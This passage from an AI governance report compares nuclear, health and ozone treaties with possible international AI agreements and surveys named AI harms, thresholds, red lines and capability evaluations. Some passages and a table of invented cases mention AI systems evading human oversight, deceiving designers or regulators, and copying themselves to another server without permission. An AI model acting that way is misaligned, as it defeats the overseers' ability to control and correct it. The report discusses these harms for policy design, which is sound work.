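If the treaty had been in force that April, the Soviet government could still have spent two days deciding whether the release was significant. Sweden would at least have had an office to call at any hour and a legal duty to notify that it could cite. The treaty probably helps most when a government is willing to warn others but unsure whom to tell or how much to say. The Swedish detectors were the real safeguard against deliberate concealment.

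### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations (IHR) leave less room for interpretation. World Health Organization (WHO) members rewrote them in 2005, after an outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS, and they now apply to 196 states, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). Each country has an office, its National IHR Focal Point, that WHO can reach at all times. When national surveillance detects a worrying event, officials work through a flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations. The current version is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

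Officials must always notify WHO of a case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For a second list of diseases, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, they answer four questions. They also answer these questions for any other event that could be of international concern, even if nobody knows the cause.

1. Is the public health impact serious?
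2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Otherwise officials wait and reassess when they know more. Eleven more detailed questions, with examples, help them decide. For instance, an event can count as serious even with very few or no human cases, as long as the risk is significant.

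In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan noticed clusters of pneumonia with no known cause. This is how the four questions apply to what people knew at about the turn of the year:

| Question | Evidence at the time | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Clusters of pneumonia in a crowded city, from a cause doctors could not identify | Probably yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | An unknown agent, which is one of Annex 2's own examples | Yes |
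| International spread? | A large city with international flights, but no known case abroad | Unclear |
| Travel or trade restrictions? | SARS, a similar event, had led to restrictions, and foreign officials were asking for information | Yes |

Two answers are clearly yes, so the rule called for notification before anyone knew whether the disease spread easily between people. Yet more than a week passed before China confirmed the cases to WHO on 3 January 2020, according to Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* By then a notice from Wuhan's health commission was circulating in online chat groups, and ProMED, an international disease-alert service, had picked it up. Outsiders learned of the danger before the official warning, as they had with Chernobyl.

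### Where the time went

The 24-hour limit is less strict than it looks, because it starts only when officials have finished their assessment. When governments negotiated changes to the regulations after the pandemic, Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand all proposed a 48-hour limit on the assessment too (WHO, 2023). The adopted article on notification has no such limit. Another annex requires countries to develop the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but it doesn't require them to finish each assessment in that time.

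Even a well-organised government may add its own step. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the British office seeks the health ministry's approval before it notifies WHO of a confirmed case of a listed disease. It has 24 hours from confirmation to do both. While laboratory confirmation is pending, the office may talk to WHO informally, which seems a sensible way to warn early without committing the government to a conclusion.

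After notification, WHO's Director-General still has to decide whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern, the organisation's formal alarm. This requires consulting the affected country and taking advice from an emergency committee. The committee split at its first meeting on COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, and the declaration came on 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in its review, *COVID-19* (2021), that doctors had spotted the cluster quickly but that the formal procedures for notification and declaration were "much too slow". According to Global Issues' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures* (2021), the panel also called February 2020 "a lost month" because many more countries could have acted on the alarm.

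Official confirmation took a little over a week, the declaration took another 27 days, and many governments then did too little for a month. A stricter reporting deadline would have shortened only the first and shortest delay. The declaration itself required little of anyone, because the regulations define the recommendations that accompany it as non-binding advice.

### What governments changed afterwards

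Amendments that governments adopted in June 2024 added an explicit mention of clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause to Annex 2, which fits the outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019. A country that lacks the information to answer the four questions "should" now keep WHO informed, where the old text said "may". The same change applies to WHO, which "should" share what it knows with other governments if a country refuses its help and the risk is large enough.

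The amendments also created a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. It applies to an infectious disease that is spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems, disrupting society or trade, and requiring rapid joint action. A high risk of the first three conditions is enough, so WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overwhelmed. But the Director-General must still consult the affected country, and countries that ignore the recommendations still face no penalty.

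The way the amendments became law may be more useful to AI negotiators than their content. Countries had ten months to object. Those that did not were bound from 19 September 2025, except for four that had rejected an earlier set of changes and had longer to decide. Only a few governments rejected the amendments, mostly citing national sovereignty. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, explains that the separate Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, binds only countries that ratify it.

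The United States was one of them. HHS (2025), the American health department, announced the rejection the day before the deadline and argued that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns. The text doesn't support this, because WHO's recommendations remain advice. Lawrence Gostin, a lawyer who helped draft the regulations, called the American claims "falsehoods", according to Health Policy Watch's *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies*. The rejection is still a warning for AI, because the country with many of the largest AI developers saw a fairly mild set of reporting rules as a threat to its sovereignty, although an earlier administration had proposed a stricter deadline.

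### How the ozone treaty kept its limits up to date

The danger to the ozone layer developed slowly and came from products that companies sold legally. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol.

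The protocol needed a common measure because countries used different chemicals, some more destructive than others. It gives each chemical a weight based on how much ozone a tonne of it destroys. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so a country that consumes 100 tonnes of each has a total of 180. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. Governments report their figures every year. A country can choose which CFCs to cut first as long as its total falls.

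The Montreal Protocol's original limits would only have halved CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. But expert panels review the science at least every four years, and the parties can tighten the limits on any chemical already on the list. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, and the decision binds all parties without further ratification. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. Adding a new chemical is slower because countries have to ratify an amendment.

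The protocol also restricts trade with countries outside it and has a fund to help developing countries with their costs. Every country has joined, and together they have cut ozone-depleting substances by about 98% from 1990 levels. The American chemical company DuPont, a leading opponent of regulation, came to support it because it had developed profitable substitutes, and this helped a great deal. The Reagan administration also pushed for a strong treaty, although it usually disliked regulation.

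This procedure would suit capability thresholds for AI. Governments could sign an agreement with loose thresholds and tighten them by vote as evidence came in, without renegotiating the whole agreement. It would work less well for a new kind of danger that nobody had listed, and Annex 2's open-ended questions are better suited to that.

### Does agreement have to wait for a crisis?

Governments signed the nuclear convention after one disaster and amended the health regulations after another. Wilkinson and colleagues consider this the normal pattern and expect AI agreements to follow it. They argue that a shock can weaken the vetoes that normally block agreement, but only briefly. They call preparing for a crisis second-best and would prefer governments to agree before anything goes wrong.

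They examine three crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to lasting international rules, in their view because it hurt all the major economies at once, officials understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers to act. One of those rules works much as an AI trigger might. Regulators score banks on their importance to the world financial system, and a bank whose score passes a set level automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital.

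In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted hospitals in Britain, which then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but very little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. Their example of failure is COVID-19. Governments disagreed about its origin, blamed one another and competed for vaccines, even though it killed more than 7 million people by the official count and perhaps 19 to 36 million in all.

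They advise settling a draft treaty's scope, main obligations and technical language in advance, and writing it in sections so that governments can choose the parts that fit the crisis. Harder questions, such as who pays and how far the agreement limits sovereignty, could wait until governments are ready to bring it into force. Their best example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol. Once governments were ready to accept the amendment, they could move quickly because a full draft had existed for years.

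This example supports drafting early, but not waiting for a crisis. HFCs endanger the climate rather than the ozone layer, and no sudden disaster preceded the amendment. Governments also agreed on the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty without a major disaster prompting them. Wilkinson and colleagues' three main cases are all crises, so they can't show how often governments reach agreement without one. They are better evidence about what makes a crisis productive.

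People who write about AI policy often hope for a warning shot, an event serious enough to make a future danger obvious but not so serious that it is too late to act. Four possible precedents had very different results.

| Event | Harm across borders | Institution already in place | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, United States, 1979 | Negligible | IAEA | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty |
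| Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Worldwide | UN Environment Programme | Montreal Protocol, two years later |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across much of Europe | IAEA | Two binding conventions, five months later |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Worldwide | WHO | Amended health regulations (2024) and a Pandemic Agreement that needs ratification (2025) |

These cases suggest that a warning shot is more likely to lead to a treaty if it harms several countries, has a clear cause, and comes when an institution is in place, a solution is available and governments' interests are reasonably aligned. A relevant institution already existed in all four cases, so this can't explain why the results differed, but it may explain why Chernobyl led to a treaty so quickly. The IAEA had technical experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Severity alone isn't enough, since the Fukushima accident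 of 2011 received the same top rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. The cases are also well-documented events that people already cite in debates about AI, so they leave out forgotten alarms that led to nothing. And once governments have signed a treaty, it is easy to conclude that their interests were aligned. The list of conditions is useful for deciding what to prepare, but it is a poor basis for predicting the result of an AI incident.

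After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, which became the model for a worldwide association of plant operators after Chernobyl. Smaller AI incidents could be useful in the same way if governments use them to build procedures, even if they sign no agreement at the time.

Governments have good reason to draft the whole agreement now and sign the least demanding parts without waiting. Contact points and a duty to notify require little of governments, and the nuclear convention needed only three of them to take effect. Governments may well agree to binding limits on AI development only after a shock. But an AI crisis might not have the features that helped them agree after Chernobyl. Its cause could be unclear, and if it hurt one major power much more than another, the less affected power might see an advantage in doing nothing.

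### How well the comparison with AI holds

Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, want governments to manage AI risk as they have managed other global risks. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as precedents. These are encouraging, but AI differs in several ways that affect how an agreement would work.

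The most important difference is that radiation, viruses and CFCs leave physical traces that other countries can measure without asking permission, while an AI model does not. If a company trained a dangerous model and used it only internally, instruments in other countries would not detect it. Foreign governments can test a model once it is on sale, but the result depends partly on how skilfully they test it, so results are harder to compare between countries than tonnes of CFC-11. After an attack, investigators may also be unable to tell which model the attacker used or whether it made any difference. The dispute over COVID-19's origin shows how much trouble an uncertain cause can create.

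It matters less that private companies build the systems. The nuclear convention makes governments responsible for reporting accidents at private plants, and private companies made CFCs too. The difficulty is that governments know little about what AI companies are doing. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that Britain's initial £100 million for its AI institute, spread over two years, was less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Governments can only pass on warnings they receive, so a duty on states to warn each other would need national laws that make companies report to their own governments. AI also has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs, because much of the biological knowledge that could make a model dangerous also makes it useful to medical researchers.

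AI also changes much faster. The amended health regulations came into force more than five years after COVID-19 appeared, and AI developers would release many generations of models in that time. A fixed list of dangerous capabilities would soon be out of date. A short list of findings that governments must always report, plus general questions for everything else, would last longer.

The experiment in which untrained volunteers used a model to help plan the production of a pathogen shows how such questions might work. Country A's officials could reasonably call the result serious, even without any victims, and the danger could easily cross borders because the model is on sale in forty countries. With two positive answers, A would have to notify the other countries.

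The nuclear convention would be a poor model for deciding who has to report, because it places the duty on the country where the accident happens. Here, country A found the danger, but the company is in country B. The health regulations cover a similar situation, since they require a country that finds an imported case of disease, or contaminated goods from abroad, to tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable.

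B would still have more reason to doubt the warning than governments usually do in the other two fields. A country that reports its own outbreak or reactor accident is believable because it admits a problem that could hurt its trade and tourism. A, by contrast, would be accusing a foreign competitor. Under the health regulations, WHO can ask the country concerned to verify a report from elsewhere, and that country has 24 hours to give an initial reply and any information it has. A similar rule for AI would require B to respond to the evidence before other governments decided whom to believe.

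## Which harms governments and experts have named

A duty to report certain findings needs a list of those findings. Governments, legislators and scientists have written several lists that could serve as a starting point, but they wrote them for different purposes and often define the same harm differently.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers named two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping "non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight (statement reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). Two months earlier, Western and Chinese scientists had proposed five red lines through a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS published them in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*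 (2024), usually known as the Beijing statement.

The European Commission later published a Code of Practice that gives developers of general-purpose AI one way to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies four "systemic risks" that developers must assess. *California Senate Bill 53*, enacted in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" and requires large developers to publish how they manage it.

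China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, also from September 2025, is guidance from two bodies under the country's internet regulator. It covers nearly thirty risks, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The main UN text is a March 2024 General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, adopted by consensus. It deals only with non-military AI, and mostly with development, access and human rights.

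| Text | Harms named | Numbers | Legal force | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | None | Political promise | 27 governments and the EU, without China |
| Beijing red lines | Copying or improving itself without approval; seeking power; help with weapons of mass destruction; autonomous cyberattacks; deceiving designers or regulators | None | None | Nobody |
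| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | None for harm; the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | Voluntary means of meeting binding duties | Developers that sign it |
| SB 53 | Expert-level help with such weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; evading control | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident; models above 10²⁶ operations | State law with civil penalties | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
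| China's Framework 2.0 | Knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons; loss of human control; misuse of open models; job losses; harmful content | None for harm | Guidance that may lead to binding standards | Nobody directly |
| UN resolution | Violations of human rights, discrimination, wider digital divides | None | Non-binding | No one, though all members accepted it |

Only SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for the harm, and that threshold fell while the bill was in the legislature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an early version that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries and a later one that required more than 50. If a model helped someone release a chemical weapon that killed 60 people, the event would count as catastrophic under Californian law but fall well short of the thousands of deaths or injuries in OpenAI's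 definition of severe harm.

### Where the lists agree and differ

All of the six texts except the UN resolution name both help with weapons of mass destruction and some form of loss of control. The Beijing scientists, the EU and California also list cyberattacks. The ministers at Seoul did not, although cybersecurity had been one of the main concerns at Bletchley six months earlier.

Chinese official documents also differ in which AI harms they cover. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested AI coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. But the government's white paper on arms control, covered in the same issue, mentions the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals and leaves out AI-driven cyberattacks and other weapons. No single Chinese document can therefore be taken as the position of the whole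 government.

The lists differ more clearly on manipulation. The EU Code covers the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. SB 53 has no such category. The Seoul ministers mentioned manipulation only as a way for a model to escape oversight, and the Beijing red line on deception covers models that mislead their designers or regulators.

Political content is even harder to agree on. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. The EU Code, by contrast, lists freedom of expression among the things that AI might endanger. China could therefore treat a filter that removes criticism of the government as a safeguard, while the EU could treat it as a harm. If an international agreement included "harmful content", each side could sign it and enforce the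 opposite of what the other intended.

Governments have mostly exempted their own military use of AI. The Seoul statement is about help for non-state actors, SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the US federal government, and the UN resolution doesn't cover military AI. The Beijing scientists made no such exception. Under their red line, no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, including that of a state's own weapons laboratory.

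The longer lists also include social harms. China's framework warns of a large fall in demand for traditional labour and of people losing the ability to learn and do research independently. The EU Code tells developers to consider mental health, the environment and concentration of power, among other things, when they look for further systemic risks. These harms may turn out to be the most widespread effects of AI, but they build up over years and have many causes, so they are poorly suited to a system of urgent warnings.

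### Do rivals mean the same thing?

The GCSP commentary of July 2026 argues that, despite their rivalry, the major powers are converging on four risks that "nobody disputes": cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably control. It cites the growing number of laws and frameworks, from the United Arab Emirates to South Korea, that mention these dangers. The article first appeared in Forbes and gives its author's views, not necessarily GCSP's.

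The four risks closely match those in the EU Code. They match the other texts less well, since neither California nor the Seoul ministers treated mass persuasion as a catastrophic or severe risk in its own right. The commentary also describes the fourth risk as the most debated and the hardest to define.

Two texts that use the same words may still lead to different decisions. Here is how four of these texts would probably apply to three invented cases.

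| Case | Seoul statement | Beijing red lines | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model turns scattered published papers into clear instructions for making a pathogen | Covered if the help is meaningful | Crossed if the help is substantial | Covered if it makes an attack significantly easier | Possibly excluded, because the information is public |
| A criminal directs a model step by step in a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage | Not named | Not crossed, because the attack is not autonomous | Covered | Not covered by the cyberattack clause, because a human supervised it |
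| A model copies itself to another server without permission, and engineers delete the copy | Named as a severe risk | Crossed | Covered as a source of loss-of-control risk | Covered only if it creates a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage |

California and the Beijing scientists both list cyberattacks, but only those that an AI system carries out on its own. Both definitions exclude attacks by a hacker who uses AI as a skilled assistant, however much damage results. The EU Code covers models that make large attacks easier, whether or not a human is involved.

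Loss of control has the widest range of meanings. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, noted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that policymakers still had no uniform definition. It proposed three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A scale like this would help if governments agreed that something had gone wrong but disagreed on whether it was an emergency.

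Translation is also a problem. Sheehan and Singer note that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. In Chinese documents it covers extreme risks from AI, the protection of models against hackers, and the control of political content. A researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted by China Daily, describes the framework's aim as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. An American official might agree with protecting national security and humanity's survival but worry about what "social stability" would require.

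Governments may also agree on what a danger is but prioritize it differently. The think tank that tested coding models accepts that very advanced AI could escape human control, but gives this risk medium-to-low priority because it considers such an escape unlikely in the near term.

The GCSP claim is therefore right about which subjects rivals are willing to discuss, and is strongest on biological and chemical weapons. It is much weaker evidence that those rivals would respond to the same event. The commentary acknowledges that their vocabulary differs and their legal instruments are often incompatible.

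### What became of the Seoul promise

At Seoul, ministers also promised to work with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks, and hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit, less than nine months later. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial session but did not join the agreement.

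Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, described the promise in stronger terms than the statement itself. "For countries, we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe," she said, according to Computer Weekly. The statement referred to a "plan" and an "ambition" to develop "proposals", so governments could fulfil it without agreeing on any thresholds.

Experts were still discussing what thresholds should look like at the time of the Paris summit. Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from AI companies, the nuclear and aviation industries, civil society and the EU's AI Office. The OECD's account of the meeting describes an "emerging consensus" among developers, who often set capability thresholds for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. But participants warned against groupthink and against applying one standard to every area,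 because cybercrime is an established problem while autonomous AI is new. They also noted that a threshold is partly a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and that a precise probability can hide this. The meeting produced no proposed threshold for governments.

Companies delivered more than governments. At Seoul, 16 of them promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not reduce enough. Twelve companies have since published safety frameworks, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares on 65 criteria. The frameworks do not share a unit of measurement. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit, found that xAI defines catastrophic misuse by expected deaths and economic damage. The institute found no public framework for three other companies.

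The laws that followed rely on these company thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose those thresholds. The EU Code also asks each developer to define and justify its own risk levels. So two companies could test equally dangerous models under the same law and reach different conclusions about whether they need more safeguards.

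It is also hard to check whether companies follow their own rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the Californian law for having no systematic way to verify compliance. The group, which campaigns for stronger regulation, expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

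### Where experts disagree about thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on expert opinion. Researchers at Oxford University, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), under 13 questions such as who should set thresholds and what should happen when a model exceeds one.

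Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and, less strongly, letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and people affected by the risks (1.08), and they wanted thresholds to be consistent between countries (1.14).

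Their views on the main types of threshold were as follows:

| Type | Should it exist? | Most relevant use | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | 1.13 | Deciding when a model needs more safeguards (1.21) | Existing evaluations are limited (1.21) |
| Red line | 1.01 | Deciding when to withdraw or shut down a system (1.07) | No universally accepted definition |
| Risk threshold | 1.07 | Informing decisions about release (1.22) | No reliable way to estimate the risk (1.23) |
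| Training-compute threshold | 0.28 | Identifying models that need a closer look (0.68) | Should not be the only test of unacceptable risk (1.20) |

Disagreement in the survey was widest over compute. Supporters like it because a company can calculate it before training begins and others can check it. Critics argue that developers are learning to build capable models with less compute. In a separate public consultation, 26 of 45 participants wanted to combine compute with other measures, and three thought it was enough alone.

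Existing laws set different compute thresholds, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU Code assumed that its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. The GCSP commentary supports an international threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, which would keep the number of models manageable but would miss a smaller model that was unusually good at biology.

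Experts agreed that a company should add safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold (1.23). They were less sure that the company should pause development and release if it could not find adequate safeguards (0.83). The second most divisive question in the survey was whether these thresholds should be used to decide on pauses at all. Experts supported a pause much more strongly when a model crossed a red line (1.27), which the survey defined as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

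The surveyed experts broadly supported using risk thresholds as a guide, but their average answer on whether exceeding one should automatically block a model's release was exactly zero. Many of them evidently want to think in terms of risk without being bound by estimates they don't trust.

On average, people from the private sector opposed using compute to select models for further scrutiny (−0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else) and opposed separate thresholds for open-weight models (−0.42, compared with 0.52). They also supported less strongly a requirement that companies notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50, compared with 1.33). The private-sector averages come from only about 25 people.

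About two thirds of the survey's participants lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, so the results can't show whether Chinese and Western experts agree. Schuett and colleagues also never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem more desirable. And the answers are two years old, which is a long time in this field.

### The Global Call and the Athens Roundtable

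In September 2025, campaigners at the UN General Assembly urged governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, led by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, they asked for the lines to be in operation by then, with "robust enforcement mechanisms." More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners, former heads of state, and leading scientists from the United States and China.

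The call mentions dangers as different as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, but does not specify which of them an agreement should prohibit. The organisers say the campaign deliberately endorses no specific red lines, because scientists and diplomats should define them together. They do offer ten examples, such as bans on AI control of nuclear launches, on systems that replicate themselves without human authorisation, and on AI-generated child abuse material.

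Avoiding precise definitions is a reasonable way to build a coalition, since each one would probably have put off some signatories. But it makes the signatures weaker evidence of agreement. A physicist who wants to ban self-improving AI and a former minister worried about election propaganda could both sign without supporting each other's red line.

The organisers' own timetable was also less ambitious than the call, because even if every step succeeded, governments would only be starting to negotiate a treaty when the call's deadline arrived. The organisers hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and define them more clearly at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. They hoped that by the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. The New Delhi declaration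 contained no red lines, and by early December 2026 governments had announced no agreement of the kind the call demanded.

The campaign brought diplomats from more than twenty countries into the discussion. Its organisers report that participants in six workshops across five countries independently identified the same six areas: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The overlap is encouraging, but the workshops were not very independent, because one campaign held them all for people interested in red lines.

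In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London for a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law. They included staff from governments, national AI institutes and frontier AI companies. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their proposals into seven areas. Two of these, critical infrastructure and human rights, are not on the campaign's list, and another combines manipulation with children's safety. The paper states that the specific red lines had notable support but not full consensus.

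Participants in the discussion who agreed on an area could still disagree over the details. Some wanted to ban AI systems that update their own parameters in real time. Others noted that companies already use AI to train and improve other AI, so any limit on self-improvement would be somewhat arbitrary. On manipulation, participants could not agree on what counts as "material" influence or how to prove that a system had caused a particular psychological harm. Several preferred to apply the existing biological and chemical weapons conventions to AI because they feared that a new treaty would be weaker.

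Many participants also warned that red lines could be purely symbolic without technical means of verification. They broadly agreed that a global treaty was less realistic than a gradual approach using government purchasing rules, model laws that countries can adapt, and independent testing before release.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an article by supporters of the Global Call, suggests that negotiators make definitions more precise by first describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication is fairly easy to define this way because copying is an identifiable action. "Power-seeking" is harder, since a harmless system may also look for more computing power to finish a task. Once the line is clear, developers would have to prove that their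 systems will not cross it. The article acknowledges that they probably could not do so for many current systems, because users keep finding ways around the safeguards. A government that applied this standard literally would have to keep most of today's leading models off the market.

### Turning one harm into a test

The lists overlap most on help with biological weapons, so this harm is a good test of how much work remains. Suppose countries A and B start with the Seoul ministers' phrase and agree to act on any model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with such a weapon. A's experiment with untrained volunteers is one way to measure this, but the two governments would still have to agree on what the test measures and what result matters. All the figures below are invented.

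They would first have to decide whose abilities matter. A model might save a trained biologist months but be little use to a complete beginner, who cannot carry out the laboratory work. The EU Code covers help to both groups, because it includes models that lower the barriers for attackers and models that increase the damage an attack could do. A test with beginners does not measure how much a model helps experts.

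The next choice is which task to use in the test. A written plan is quick to test and fairly safe. Laboratory work with a harmless organism would be more convincing but takes longer and costs more. The EU Code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. If the test took six months, a newer model might replace the one being tested before anyone knew the result.

The comparison group matters just as much. Suppose 10% of beginners succeed with a search engine, 24% with an older AI model that anyone can download, and 26% with the new model. The new model adds 16 percentage points over the search engine but only 2 over the older model. If governments always compared a new model with the best one already available, ten successive models could each add 2 points and pass, while the success rate rose by a total of 20 points. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by excluding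 information only if it is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. B could fairly reply that restricting the new model would achieve little while the older one remains free to download.

A and B would then need to choose a limit and decide how certain they must be that a model exceeds it. Say they choose 15 percentage points and test 50 people with a search engine and 50 with the new model. Five people in the first group succeed and 13 in the second, which is a difference of 16 points. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 31 points. The verdict depends on the rule:

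- If the best estimate decides, the model has crossed the threshold.
- If A must show with 95% confidence that the difference is more than 15 points, it has not.
- If the developer must show with the same confidence that the difference is less than 15 points, the model fails.

Even with 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the plausible range would be about 11 to 21 points, which still includes the limit. The governments therefore have to decide who bears the burden of proof, which the Beijing scientists put on developers.

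They must also specify which version of the model to test, or A and B could reach opposite verdicts just because each tested a different one. The EU Code says that evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and should be at least as good as the likely attackers at drawing out its abilities. Testing that version measures what the model could do if its safeguards failed, while testing the version on sale would show what an ordinary user can get from it today.

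Finally, they have to decide what a positive result means. A second IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), recommends early-warning thresholds below the red lines. A and B might agree to warn each other at 8 points and require extra safeguards at 15. They would also have to decide whether a red line prohibits the capability itself, the release of a capable model without safeguards, or any answer that helps an attacker. Prohibiting the capability could deprive medical researchers of a useful tool, even if the safeguards worked.

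With these choices made, the Seoul phrase might become a rule that a model needs extra safeguards if, with its existing ones removed, it raises the success rate of people without laboratory training by at least 15 percentage points. Participants would have 20 working days to complete an agreed set of harmless laboratory tasks, and the comparison group would have a search engine but no AI. The best estimate of the increase would be used to judge whether the model reaches the limit. B might still want a limit of 25 points, but both governments could measure the quantity they were arguing about.

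## Whether different countries' tests detect the same danger

An agreed threshold is of little use if laboratories in two countries apply it to the same model and reach opposite conclusions. National AI institutes have run three joint exercises since 2024 to learn why their results differ. In one, three institutes gave the same reading test to a single model, and its scores ranged from 73 to 83 out of 100.

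### How an evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation begins with a threat scenario, which specifies an attacker, a target and the help a model might give. Suppose country A's laboratory is worried about a small criminal group that can write simple programs and wants to break into a hospital's network. The testers can't attack a real hospital, so they choose tasks that need the same skills. Common ones are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a secret string of text by exploiting a weakness planted in a computer system.

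The testers then decide what the model may use. They might give it a command line, a programming language and a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They also choose whether to test the version on sale or one without safeguards. Before the final run, they try different instructions and settings to get the model's best performance, a process evaluators call elicitation. If they do this badly, they will underestimate what the model can do.

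In the final run, the model attempts each task one or more times. Scoring is simple when the answer is a secret string, which either matches or doesn't. When the answer is a long plan or a conversation, human experts or a second AI model have to judge it. The laboratory then calculates an overall score and compares it with the threshold.

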